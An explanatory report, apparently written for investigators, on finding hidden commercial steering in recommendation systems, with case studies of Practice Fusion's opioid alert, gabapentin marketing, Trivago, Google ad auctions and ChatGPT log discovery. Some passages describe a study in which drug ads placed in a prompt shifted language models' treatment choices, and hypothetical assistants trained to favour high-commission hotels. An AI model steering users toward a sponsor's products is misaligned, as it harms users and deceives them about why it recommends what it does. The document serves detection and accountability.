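Practice Fusion understood that it was unlawful to sell an alert based on the sponsor's expected return on investment (ROI). On 23 April, the employee who had built the model told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal. We'll walk the client through the ROI." A senior vice president later praised the final slides because they would let the team "voice over" the commercial impact, and wrote the next day that the goal was "to sell it as a study". In May, another employee asked for the "final pricing model", then explained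 with a winking face that this meant the ROI spreadsheet.

In September Practice Fusion pitched the roughly $1 million project to marketing staff from all three brands. The proposal included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a legitimate medical project. According to an internal email the next day, the product managers "could care less" about the research, and for them "this was all about marketing".

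Under the contract, which took effect on 1 March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, of which $144,600 was for a "Retrospective Analysis" and $815,100 was for work on the alert. Both companies said that the project would follow national guidelines and would "not encourage the prescribing" of any product specific to Purdue. An investigator who had requested only the contract would have found a research project that promised to be neutral.

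The edit history shows that in January 2016 Purdue's director of eMarketing asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. The director expected this to prompt doctors to reconsider the patient's treatment at follow-up. Five days later Practice Fusion's director of national accounts, who was not a physician, replied with a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience treating pain, approved the change.

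Two weeks after the contract took effect, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments, to start with immediate-release opioids if they prescribed any, and to use the lowest effective dose. The people designing the alert at both companies reviewed the guideline but left out its recommendations. They took their list of treatments from a medical journal article that was explicitly not meant as clinical instruction for chronic pain, and added opioids to the list. The article named extended-release formulations as a risk factor for overdose.

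The alert went live in July 2016. It first prompted doctors to record a pain score from zero to ten. For patients with repeated scores of four or more, or with a diagnosis of chronic pain, it then suggested a questionnaire about the pain, followed by a follow-up plan. The doctor filled in the plan from a menu of treatments.

In December Practice Fusion reported the results to Purdue. The alert had appeared in 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. The presenters described "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting noted that the alert had not received proper legal review and considered pausing it. The papers that Practice Fusion's staff then gathered for a belated review did not explain the alert's commercial purpose. The alert stayed in use until spring 2019 and appeared more than 230 million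 times.

Practice Fusion paid $145 million to resolve this and other matters, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. A judge did not sentence Purdue until 28 April 2026 (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal sentence*). The criminal penalties, which also covered other crimes, came to more than $5 billion (Department of Justice, *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*).

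### Comparing the alert with the documents

A doctor who saw only the menu had little reason to suspect a payment. It listed nine options alphabetically, from "Adjuvant pharmacotherapy" to "Surgical Procedure", and named no brands. "Opioid Therapy" came sixth, with the extended-release kind in brackets. Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it could expect most of any growth in that market even if the menu didn't name its products. An investigator who searches a chatbot's answers only for sponsors' names would miss this kind of promotion. It helps to count product categories too, and to ask for the sponsor's share of each.

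The CDC guideline is the user-interest baseline. Contrary to the guideline, the menu presented extended-release opioids as equal to safer treatments and offered them to patients who had never taken an opioid. A pain specialist could have noticed this without a subpoena, but might well have blamed careless design. The emails show the motive, and the edit history connects it to the menu, because a marketer asked for a change and the next draft contained it.

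That is good evidence that the sponsor's interest changed what the software recommended, which is the causal link needed to show commercial steering. The documents are poor evidence of whether the recommendations then changed what doctors prescribed. According to the Department of Justice, providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. But the later alerts appeared only for patients with chronic pain or repeated high scores, so doctors who treated many such patients were more likely to see them.

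Suppose two doctors each have 100 patients and prescribe an extended-release opioid to 10% of those with chronic pain. If the first has 40 such patients and the second has 10, the first writes four prescriptions and the second writes one. The first doctor also sees far more alerts, but the fourfold difference in prescriptions would appear even if neither doctor read them. The "general shift" in the December presentation has a similar weakness, because prescribing could have been changing for other reasons.

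Practice Fusion's slides for that meeting also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment compared. Both companies had this figure and kept the alert running for two more years, so it is evidence of what they knew. It is weaker evidence that the drugs worked worst, since doctors may give them to patients with the most stubborn pain.

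The kickback charges did not depend on the alert's effect on prescribing. According to the Department of Justice, Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase opioid sales, and that the company knew paying for such recommendations was unlawful.

The Department of Justice also alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen other deals of this kind. Sponsors allegedly helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for when an alert appeared and, in some cases, drafted the wording. Practice Fusion settled these claims without a finding of liability. The allegations are still useful when drafting a request, since a sponsor who controls when a message appears may not care much about its wording. In a chatbot, the equivalents of the guidelines and criteria would be the sources it searches and the rule for when it brings up a product.

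The case also suggests searching a company's email for the terms its staff use, since a search for "kickback" would probably have missed most of the messages above. Practice Fusion's staff wrote about "commercial impact" and "conversion", and one employee noticed that Purdue kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions. A summary of the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, with the word "APPROPRIATELY" in capitals. Some companies use code names instead, as Google did with Project Bernanke, a programme that altered bids in its ad auctions. An investigator can learn these terms from a first batch of documents and then search again.

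### The gabapentin documents

Purdue paid to change the software, but a drug company can also influence the evidence that doctors, guideline writers and clinical chatbots rely on. The documents about gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, show in unusual detail how one company did this.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved gabapentin in 1993 as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other conditions (off-label use), but the manufacturer generally may not market it for those uses. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then a Pfizer subsidiary, paid $430 million to resolve charges that it had promoted gabapentin for unapproved uses, according to NEJM Clinician.

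A whistleblower's lawsuit had brought to light the first set of documents, mostly from 1994 to 1998. Steinman and colleagues' *Narrative review* (2006) found that the company promoted the drug through medical education courses, consultants' meetings and research. It recruited local doctors as champions and encouraged "key customers" to take part in studies. Doctors commonly see such activities as "unbiased or scientific", Steinman said in UCSF's *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (2006). Several strategic plans listed a large trial called STEPS, rather than its expected findings, as a key marketing tool, according to Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*.

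Practice Fusion's plan to sell its alert "as a study" therefore had precedents. When a sponsor funds research on a recommendation model, the investigator should ask whether the money came from the marketing budget and who decided what to measure.

Later suits by consumers and health insurers, including Kaiser v. Pfizer, produced more documents. Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, examined over 20,000 pages. For each of four unapproved uses, they found a "marketing assessment" that compared ways to increase sales. An "indication strategy" meant running trials and seeking FDA approval, while a "publication strategy" meant running trials only to spread the results through medical journals. The 1996 assessment for migraine recommended the publication strategy, with results to be published "if positive", because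 approval would come too close to the end of the patent.

For example, Study 945-224 compared three doses of gabapentin with a placebo for nerve pain caused by diabetes. The company's report of February 2000 found no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome. Staff wanted two British studies with more favourable results to appear first, and a senior marketing manager wrote that marketing was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". The company did not submit a paper on the trial to a journal until March 2002, and two journals turned it down. The results appeared in a 2003 review that pooled five company trials and claimed an overall benefit. A medical writing firm had drafted the review around a list of "key messages", and the published version didn't mention the firm.

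In another case, staff exchanged emails titled "spinning Serpell", a reference to the trial's lead investigator, and asked how to make some comparisons "sound better than it looks on the graphs". Vedula and colleagues found spin in reports of 8 of the 12 published trials they studied. Negative trials also tended to appear in journals with smaller circulations, though the journals' own choices may partly explain that.

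They found much of this by comparing each trial's internal protocol and report with the published version. *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents* made the same comparison to check whether the published analyses matched the planned ones. An investigator can do the same with a deployer that publishes tests of its own model. If the travel company announces that an evaluation found no bias towards high-commission hotels, the investigator can request every evaluation the company ran, the plan for each one, and the emails about which to publish.

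Publications like these also complicate the use of guidelines as a baseline. A chatbot that summarised the gabapentin literature faithfully would have passed on Pfizer's marketing even if Pfizer had paid the deployer nothing. That would not be commercial steering by the deployer, and the deployer's files would contain no record of it.

Gabapentin prescriptions rose over the period, but Vedula and colleagues could not establish how much the publications had contributed. The Practice Fusion documents have the same main weakness. The gabapentin paper's senior author, Kay Dickersin, was an expert witness for the plaintiffs, although the quotations come from Pfizer's own records.

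### Clinical assistants that carry drug advertising

OpenEvidence, a free chatbot for doctors, now uses a business model similar to Practice Fusion's, earning part of its revenue from drug advertising. About 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to an NBC News report quoted in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. By comparison, Practice Fusion's alert took almost five months to reach 21 million visits.

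Carrying ads does not make a clinical assistant biased, and the law treats an ad beside a recommendation differently from payment for the recommendation itself. Before Practice Fusion sold influence over clinical decisions, one of its employees made this distinction in an April 2014 email, contrasting a marketing banner with using "sponsored money" to influence those decisions, which had "legal implications".

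If a language model reads an ad, the ad can unintentionally influence its recommendations. A team from Harvard and Mount Sinai tested this with 12 models and 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, each model chose among four drugs for a patient. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that placing a clearly labelled ad before the question raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The ad described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French account of the study.

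The effect exceeded 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models in the test showed no clear effect. The ads shifted recommendations among acceptable treatments rather than toward unsuitable ones, so the answers still complied with guidelines, and only 29.9% of them mentioned the ad. The CDC guideline exposed the Practice Fusion alert because the alert violated it, but a guideline that allows four drugs would not reveal steering among them.

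The study inserted the ad directly into the question, but a real product may keep ads away from the model, as OpenAI says ChatGPT does. The complete text the model received is therefore one of the most valuable items to request from a company that runs an ad-funded assistant, because finding the ad there would refute any claim that the model never received it.

No agency appears to have announced an inquiry into an ad-funded clinical assistant, though several have come close. By January 2024 Justice Department lawyers were sending companies demands about algorithms and prompts in medical records, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ’s Healthcare Probes of AI Tools Rooted in Purdue Pharma Case* (2024). Morgan Lewis' *DOJ and HHS Announce Joint False Claims Act Working Group* (2025) reports that the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services set up a joint group on health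 care fraud in July 2025. The Department of Justice's *DOJ-HHS False Claims Act Working Group* lists the group's priorities, which include drug kickbacks and the manipulation of health record systems to drive inappropriate use of products covered by Medicare. An assistant that doctors consult separately may not count as a health record system, but a kickback case would not require it to be one.

Members of Congress have asked related questions. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) announced in January that he had written to seven technology companies about advertising in their chatbots, but OpenEvidence was not among them. Bloomberg Law's *Senators Press HHS Tech Official on AI Use in Health Records* (2026) reports that senators questioned a health official in March about AI in patients' records.

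A private lawsuit could have brought out some of OpenEvidence's documents. OpenEvidence and Doximity, another health AI company, had sued each other, but *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that they settled in October. The reported claims concerned corporate espionage and harassment, so the case might not have covered advertisers' influence anyway.

### What documents leave out

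Attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. That may include much of a launch review, particularly if lawyers ran it. But the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into a business discussion doesn't make it privileged. In US federal lawsuits, a company that withholds documents as privileged must describe them well enough for the other side to assess the claim. The investigator can ask for the ordinary business papers that went to the reviewers, even if the lawyers' advice stays secret. Approval means little if the reviewers didn't know what they were approving, as Practice Fusion's papers for Purdue's legal review illustrate.

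Internal documents are less revealing when staff word them carefully. Practice Fusion's staff left the return on investment out of the written proposal and explained it aloud. Prosecutors know this because an employee emailed the instruction to do so. A more disciplined company would have given that instruction aloud too. Testimony can fill such gaps, and the best people to question are often those who attended meetings about a deal without working on it, such as the Purdue lawyer who wanted to pause the alert.

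Companies also delete documents, often for ordinary reasons. The duty to preserve them generally begins once a company can reasonably expect litigation, so an engineer who overwrote a system prompt a year earlier may have broken no rule. If a company loses electronic records after the duty begins, a US federal court can order measures to repair the harm, but it can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. An investigator should therefore send a preservation demand early and name prompts, ranking settings and experiment records in it, because an engineer told only to preserve "documents" may not think of them.

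The surviving documents can also be one-sided. The plaintiff had submitted most of the documents that Steinman and colleagues read, and the researchers warned that these might not fully represent the company's marketing. The Practice Fusion statement is an agreed summary written to support criminal charges, so it has little room for emails that undercut those charges. However, Practice Fusion had to publish documents about its conduct on a website, so outsiders can check some of the context.

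The hardest case is steering that nobody wrote down because an automatic process found it. Suppose an alert system tries ten wordings, shows each one in 50,000 visits and keeps whichever brings in the most revenue from sponsors. The winning wording might succeed because it makes doctors slightly more worried about untreated pain. If nobody at the company asks why it won, the emails would show only that it performed best.

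Nathaniel Mendell, a former acting US attorney, asked in an interview with Bloomberg Law, "Where would you find the fingerprints?" Owen Foster, who led the Practice Fusion investigation, said that even that company had made some effort at compliance, whereas an AI system could rewrite its own code and issue new alerts without review. Former prosecutors expected investigators to look for emails about a system's design and projections of return on investment, analyse prescriptions statistically, and hope that a programmer would come forward.

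In the example, someone still had to define "best". If they defined it as revenue from sponsors, that definition should appear in the code or the experiment records even if no email mentions it. A definition based on clicks is more ambiguous, because it doesn't refer to money but the company may have chosen it after noticing that sponsored items got more clicks.

The way a company steers also affects how much an investigator can conclude from finding nothing. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half steer their users. If people do the steering, perhaps 60 of the 100 companies that steer leave an incriminating email, and so do 5 of the 100 that don't, through loose talk. Of the 135 companies without such an email, 40 (30%) steer. If an optimiser does the steering, perhaps only 10 of the companies that steer leave such an email, while the other group still has 5. Then 90 of the 185 companies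 without one (49%) steer, which is almost the same as the 50% the investigator started with.

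## Finding a hidden commercial term in a ranking system: the ad-tech cases

When a company ranks options with an explicit formula, experts can look for the payment in the formula, even if no email mentions it. The most detailed public example is the case that Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, brought against the hotel comparison site Trivago in 2018. Cases against Google, LendEDU and Coupang show other places where a commercial term can be hidden, though parts of them rest on allegations that no court has tested.

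### How Trivago chose its top offer

Trivago's website compared different booking sites' prices for the same hotel. For each hotel, it showed one offer in large green type, three in smaller grey type, and the rest behind a "More Deals" button. Most users who clicked chose the green offer. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), users clicked on a green offer in 20 million sessions and on an offer behind the button in 1.4 million between December 2016 and early January 2018.

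Trivago's television advertisements promised viewers their ideal hotel "for the best price", and one of them aired 10,933 times. The advertisements did not mention that booking sites paid Trivago whenever a user clicked on one of their offers, even if the user didn't book. Each site chose how much to bid per click, known as the cost per click (CPC), subject to a minimum. From October 2017 Trivago referred to "compensation" from booking sites, but only in text that appeared when a user hovered over a small icon.

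The CPC affected the choice of green offer in two ways. First, Trivago removed any offer whose CPC was below a confidential minimum, so the cheapest offer for a hotel might not appear. Second, a formula gave each remaining offer a composite score, and the offer with the highest score took the green position. The most important inputs were the offer's price and its CPC, which Trivago first multiplied by an adjustment called the priority modifier. The modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago described as a measure of the quality of the booking site's web page. Apart from price, the formula ignored everything about the room, including whether it came with breakfast.

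### What the experts did

The ACCC's expert was Victor Bajanov, an analyst at the data firm Quantium, and Trivago's was David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. They worked from source code, pseudocode, written descriptions, and a record of offers in four Australian cities on three dates between December 2017 and April 2018. Bajanov lacked some of the formula's weights when he wrote his first report, so he estimated them from the data. The record included offers that the threshold had removed but did not mark them, so the experts could not tell from it which offers users had seen. An investigator who requests similar data should also ask which offers the system removed and why.

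Bajanov first measured what moved the composite score and found that price mattered most, followed by CPC. But many offers score too low to have a chance of winning, and he thought it more useful to ask what separated the winners from the rest, so he trained a gradient boosting model to predict which offer would take the green position. In that model, CPC was by far the most important factor, and price hardly mattered.

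Parkes called this use of the method "critically flawed". He changed the inputs, applied Trivago's actual formula and measured how the choice of winner changed. By this measure, price had the most influence and cost per click (CPC) the second most.

| Input | Relative importance in predicting the winners (Bajanov) | Relative importance when the inputs change (Parkes) |
|---|---|---|
| CPC | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
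| Offer price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Parkes explained the gap by describing apartments in his own neighbourhood. They all rent for about the same amount, because nobody visits one that costs too much. In a model that predicted which apartments people chose, natural light would appear to matter and rent would not, even though rent matters so much that every landlord has to match the going rate.

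A made-up formula can reproduce the disagreement. Suppose the score is 5 × CPC − price. Site 1 offers a room for $100 with a CPC of $0.50 and scores −97.50. Site 2 offers it for $102 with a CPC of $1.20, scores −96, and wins. If every hotel's offers are this close in price, CPC will predict nearly every winner. But if Site 2 raised its price to $110, it would score −104 and lose, so price has a large effect too.

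The experts agreed that each method was valid for the question it addressed. The judge did not choose between the methods, because the CPC was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures.

The most direct evidence that a company's earnings caused its recommendations would be the share of hotels for which the payment changed the winner. Neither column of the table gives that share, but anyone with the formula and the data can compute it by giving every offer the same CPC, putting back the offers that the threshold removed, and counting how many winners change. With these changes, Site 1 would win in the example.

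The experts agreed that the green offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. In nearly half of those, the price difference was no more than 1%, so the figure overstates how much money was at stake. But in about 11% of all listings, the green offer cost over 10% more than the cheapest. When the green offer was not the cheapest, it had a higher cost per click than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time, or in about 64% of all listings.

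### Trivago's defence

Trivago argued that a high CPC is a sign of a good offer, because a booking site will pay more for a click that is likely to end in a booking. Parkes supported this with searches of the site on three days in July and August 2019. He compared 85 green offers with the cheapest offer displayed for the same hotel, recording features such as free cancellation and breakfast. The statistically significant differences he found favoured the green offers.

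The judge was not persuaded. The experts had no information about how booking sites decided what to bid, and a site might bid more because it makes a larger profit on each booking. Parkes had not estimated what the extra features were worth, so he could not say whether they justified the higher price. He had also left out offers below the minimum CPC. The fictional travel company would face the same objections if it argued that hotel B's 20% commission was a sign of quality.

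Trivago appealed and lost before three judges of the Federal Court of Australia in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). It had objected that Bajanov's model was based only on the algorithm's results and not on how the algorithm worked. The judges replied that Trivago had given no good reason why someone could not infer how an algorithm works from its results. This is probably the most useful part of the case for an investigator who cannot get the code.

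The judges also pointed out that Trivago knew best how its algorithm worked but had called none of its staff to testify. It had not even given Parkes everything he needed to analyse the algorithm fully.

It was enough for the ACCC to show that many green offers were neither the cheapest nor better in some other way. It did not have to prove that the CPC was the main factor in choosing them. The ACCC's chair said in *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates* that the rankings were "based primarily" on payment, which goes further than the court did.

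### The penalty and the harm

In April 2022 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. Trivago had argued for no more than A$15 million and the ACCC for at least A$90 million. *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) gives figures that both sides agreed on for December 2016 to September 2019. In that period, users clicked about 57 million times on a green offer that was not the cheapest. Excluding clicks on the site's map, Trivago earned about A$92 million from these clicks, at least A$53 million more than if users had clicked on the cheapest offer. It earned about A$1.71 per click instead of A$0.72.

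Travellers who booked these more expensive offers paid an estimated A$30 million more than they would have for the cheapest ones, after allowing for cancellations. The judge inferred that nearly all of them would have chosen the cheapest offer if they had known about it. Some might still have chosen a more expensive offer for its extras or better room, but Trivago had no data on which offers included these.

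The loss per person was small. Where Trivago could track bookings, about 3% of clicks led to one, which implies the average traveller overpaid by just over A$20. Few people would notice that on a hotel bill, so complaints would have been a poor guide to the scale of the problem.

Trivago argued that its benefit was tiny because it spent most of its revenue on advertising. At its Australian profit margin of 3.25%, the extra A$53 million in revenue would have produced only A$1.7 million in profit. The judge considered both figures relevant. The revenue figure is more informative for an investigator because it measures what Trivago gained from placing those offers first, while the profit figure also depends on how much it chose to spend on television.

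The judge found that Trivago had designed the algorithm intentionally, but that there was not enough evidence to decide how far senior managers were involved. The court barred Trivago for five years from presenting a green offer as the best one when it was not, but did not order the company to remove the CPC from its formula.

In principle, Trivago could have kept ranking by payment if it had made this clear. Instead, its disclosures listed payment last among several factors, and the appeal judges found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Trivago had chosen unclear language. SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court*, a commentary for technology lawyers, warns companies that a short description of an algorithm will not convince a judge.

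### Google's ad auctions

Google runs auctions in which publishers sell advertising space on their websites to advertisers. Both are Google's customers, so these cases concern harm to businesses, not to people looking for advice. They are useful because the alleged commercial terms were not weights in a formula.

In a 2020 lawsuit, Texas and other states alleged that Google had misled publishers about how its auctions worked. Publishers believed they were selling through second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. According to the states, Google's Project Bernanke secretly changed some of the bids before they reached the auction.

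Suppose two advertisers who use Google's buying tool bid $10 and $8 for an ad space, and the best bid from outside the tool is $6. In an honest auction, the $10 bidder wins and the publisher receives $8 (ignoring fees). Under the alleged scheme, Google withholds the $8 bid, so the publisher receives $6. The winning advertiser still pays $8, and Google puts the $2 difference into a pool.

In the next auction, Google's best advertiser bids $5 and an outsider bids $6. The outsider should win and pay $5. Google instead uses the pool to raise its advertiser's bid to $7, and that advertiser wins. The publisher receives $6, with $5 from the advertiser and $1 from the pool. Over the two auctions, the publisher has received $12 instead of $13, and the pool still holds $1.

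The publisher could not detect this from its own records, because the winner and price of each auction would look normal. Google's average commission might not reveal it either, since the average can stay the same if Google spends everything it withholds. An investigator would need to compare every bid as the advertiser's software calculated it with the bid that entered the auction. Any unexplained difference could be the hidden term.

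Project Bernanke became widely known in 2021, after Google filed a court document without properly redacting it. In it, Google acknowledged that the programme existed and that it did not disclose the details to publishers, but denied doing anything improper. The states also made allegations about other undisclosed programmes, including Dynamic Revenue Share, which varied Google's usual 20% commission from one auction to the next.

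The US government and a group of states brought a separate case in Virginia, which went to a 15-day trial in September 2024. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, one for the software that publishers use to manage their ad space and one for the ad exchanges that auction it. Because this was an antitrust ruling, it did not depend on whether Google had deceived anyone, and it does not settle the Texas allegations about Project Bernanke.

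In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*, Montoya (2026) writes that the ruling also covered policies that manipulated auctions in Google's favour, including First Look and Last Look. First Look let Google's exchange buy an ad space before rival exchanges could bid in real time. Last Look let it see the best rival bid before setting its own. If that bid was $4, Google's exchange could win with $4.01, even when its own bidder would have paid $6. Estimating weights could not reveal this advantage, because it comes from the order of events. The evidence would be in system logs that record when each bidder received which information.

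After the ruling, the Justice Department said Google had "destroyed and hid information that exposed its illegal conduct". Brinkema had criticised Google for failing to preserve internal chats, but she decided the case on the trial evidence, without needing to assume the missing messages were unfavourable.

The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange. On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to order a sale or to make Google open-source its auction logic (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). She instead ordered Google to change how the system operates (ABC News, 2026, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business but spares it*). Publishing the code would have let publishers check whether the auction favoured Google. Without it, they will have to rely on Google's compliance and on whoever enforces the order.

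### Positions for sale

LendEDU, a US website that compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards, told users that its information was objective and that payments from lenders did not affect its rankings. In a 2020 complaint, the FTC alleged that LendEDU had sold higher rankings and ratings to companies that paid for them. It also alleged that about 90% of the site's 126 reviews on Trustpilot came from employees, their friends and family, or other associates. LendEDU and its managers agreed to pay $350,000 without admitting the allegations, so no court tested the evidence.

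If the FTC was right, LendEDU sold positions in its rankings, so finding the commercial term did not require a statistical model. An investigator could compare dated invoices with dated copies of the rankings to see whether lenders moved up after paying. Because LendEDU had promised that payment did not affect the rankings, the FTC did not have to show that borrowers ended up with worse loans.

Coupang, South Korea's largest online shop, sells its own stock and private-label goods alongside products from outside sellers. It told shoppers that its default ranking reflected factors such as sales and customer preferences. In 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission found that Coupang had pushed its own products up the list and had organised employees to review its private-label goods. The commission fined Coupang 162.8 billion won, about $120 million.

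The Commission found that Coupang favoured certain products in several ways. For some, Coupang multiplied the ordinary search score by 1.5, so a product with a score of 60 would rise to 90 and pass a rival with 80. For others, it fixed the position directly, whatever the score. An expert who analysed only the scoring formula would have found the multiplier but missed the fixed positions, because they take effect after the formula has run. The employee reviews would have been even harder to find in the code, because they would enter the ranking as ordinary customer reviews. Only a comparison of reviewers' names with staff records would expose them.

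Coupang replied that deciding how to display products is a basic part of retailing, and it challenged the decision in the Seoul High Court. In October 2024 the court suspended the order requiring Coupang to change its practices while the case continued, but left the fine in force. The findings described here are therefore the regulator's, not a court's. Coupang's argument has some force for a shop that makes no claims about how it arranges its products, but less for one that tells customers its ranking reflects what other customers like.

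### When there is no formula to read

Many systems built around a learned model also use ordinary code, which can remove options before the model ranks them, as Trivago's threshold did, or fix positions afterwards, as Coupang did. Investigators can still look for these rules by requesting the full list of options before and after each step and checking which ones disappeared or moved.

The model is harder to examine. Parkes could change the CPC and watch the winner change because the CPC was an input to the formula. Suppose the fictional travel company trained its assistant to maximise revenue, using bookings from a year when hotel B paid 20%. The assistant may have learned to recommend hotels like B without ever seeing a commission. If the investigator then set every commission to zero, the recommendations would stay the same. With Trivago's formula, that result would have meant that payment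 had no influence on the score, but here it would mean only that current commissions have no influence, and the investigator would have to look at how the company trained the model.

Bajanov's approach carries over more easily. It requires only a record of the options and the choices, so it works on a model that nobody can read, and the Australian appeal judges accepted this kind of inference. But Trivago was unusually easy to study because the competing offers were for the same hotel and the experts had a complete list of about ten inputs. A chatbot may read thousands of words of descriptions and reviews. If hotels that pay high commissions also write better descriptions, and the investigator's data don't measure writing quality, a statistical model will attribute the effect of the writing to the commission.

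The deployer of a language model could also use Trivago's failed defence much more effectively. Trivago's formula had no information about the room, so the company had to argue that the bids indirectly reflected quality. A language model that reads the descriptions might be responding to quality itself. If the deployer claimed this, an investigator could not refute it by pointing to a list of inputs.

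The landing page score is the closest thing in the Trivago case to a learned model. Neither expert could find out how Trivago calculated it, and the judge refused to treat it as a measure of quality because nobody from Trivago had testified about how it worked. So a company that relies on an unexplained score in its defence may get no credit for it. But the ACCC could see the CPC elsewhere in the formula. If the whole ranking had come from a single unexplained score, the ACCC would still have had to prove that payment influenced it, and could not have done so from Trivago's silence alone.

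## Testing the company's logs

A log records each request to a system, the system's answer and what the user did next. An investigator can use logs to study a model that nobody can read, much as Bajanov studied which offers won on Trivago. The results depend heavily on which fields the company kept and which records it hands over.

### What to ask for

The table shows what a useful record of one search on the fictional travel assistant would contain.

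| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Query and conversation | "Quiet room near the station on Friday, under $120" | Establishes what the user asked for |
| Candidates | 34 hotels, six of which a rule removed, with the reason | Reveals options that the user never saw |
| Scores | Predicted booking rate of 6% for hotel A and 4% for hotel B | Separates close decisions from easy ones |
| Price and commission at the time | A: $100 and 10%; B: $110 and 20% | Identifies the favoured item on that date |
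| Position and wording | B named first, as "a guest favourite" | Captures how the assistant promoted each hotel |
| Version of the model, prompt and settings | Prompt dated 3 June | Links a change in recommendations to a change in the system |
| Choice | The user booked B | Measures the response |
| Later events | Cancellation, refund or complaint | Gives a partial check on whether the choice suited the user |

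Most companies probably keep these fields in several systems, so the request should include an identifier that links them. Each record has to show the commission rate in force at the time of the search. If hotel B's commission rose from 10% to 20% in June and the company fills in today's rate for the whole year, the investigator can't compare how the assistant treated B before and after the change.

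An auditor can check whether the log is complete by comparing it with the company's accounts. If hotels paid commission on 52,000 bookings in a quarter and the log contains only 47,000, the company has to explain the missing 5,000.

The sample should be a random draw from all sessions, including those in which the assistant recommended nothing or the user left without booking. The data that the travel site Expedia released for a 2013 competition were not sampled this way. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) reports that 91.6% of the ordinary searches in the data ended in a booking, because Expedia had deliberately oversampled successful searches. The data therefore greatly overstate how often people who search for a hotel book one.

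The investigator should choose which sessions to sample. For example, the company can first list every session number, and the investigator can then pick from the list with a random number generator. It also helps to sample extra sessions from the weeks around a change in commission, prompt or model, and to give them less weight when calculating overall averages.

About 1,900 showings of each kind of hotel are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between booking rates of 4% and 6%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 5% and 6% takes about 8,200 of each kind. A general-purpose chatbot requires a much larger starting sample. If one conversation in 2,000 asks for a hotel, finding 10,000 that do takes 20 million conversations.

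### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

The leading example of a court compelling an AI company to hand over chat records is a copyright case in New York federal court. The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in what the National Law Review (2026) describes as a combination of 16 lawsuits. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how it used their work, not to look for steering.

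The first dispute was over the deletion of logs. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The court lifted this duty for new conversations from late September 2025.

In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed, and the plaintiffs accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI had drawn the sample at random from logs from December 2022 to November 2024, leaving out business, education and developer customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

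OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the three privacy protections that satisfied Stein: the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting who can see the logs. Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly wiretapped phone calls, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

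The ruling on searches is especially useful for a steering case. If the travel company handed over only the conversations that mention hotel B, the investigator would not see the similar users who heard only about hotel A, and so could not calculate how often the assistant recommended B when both were available.

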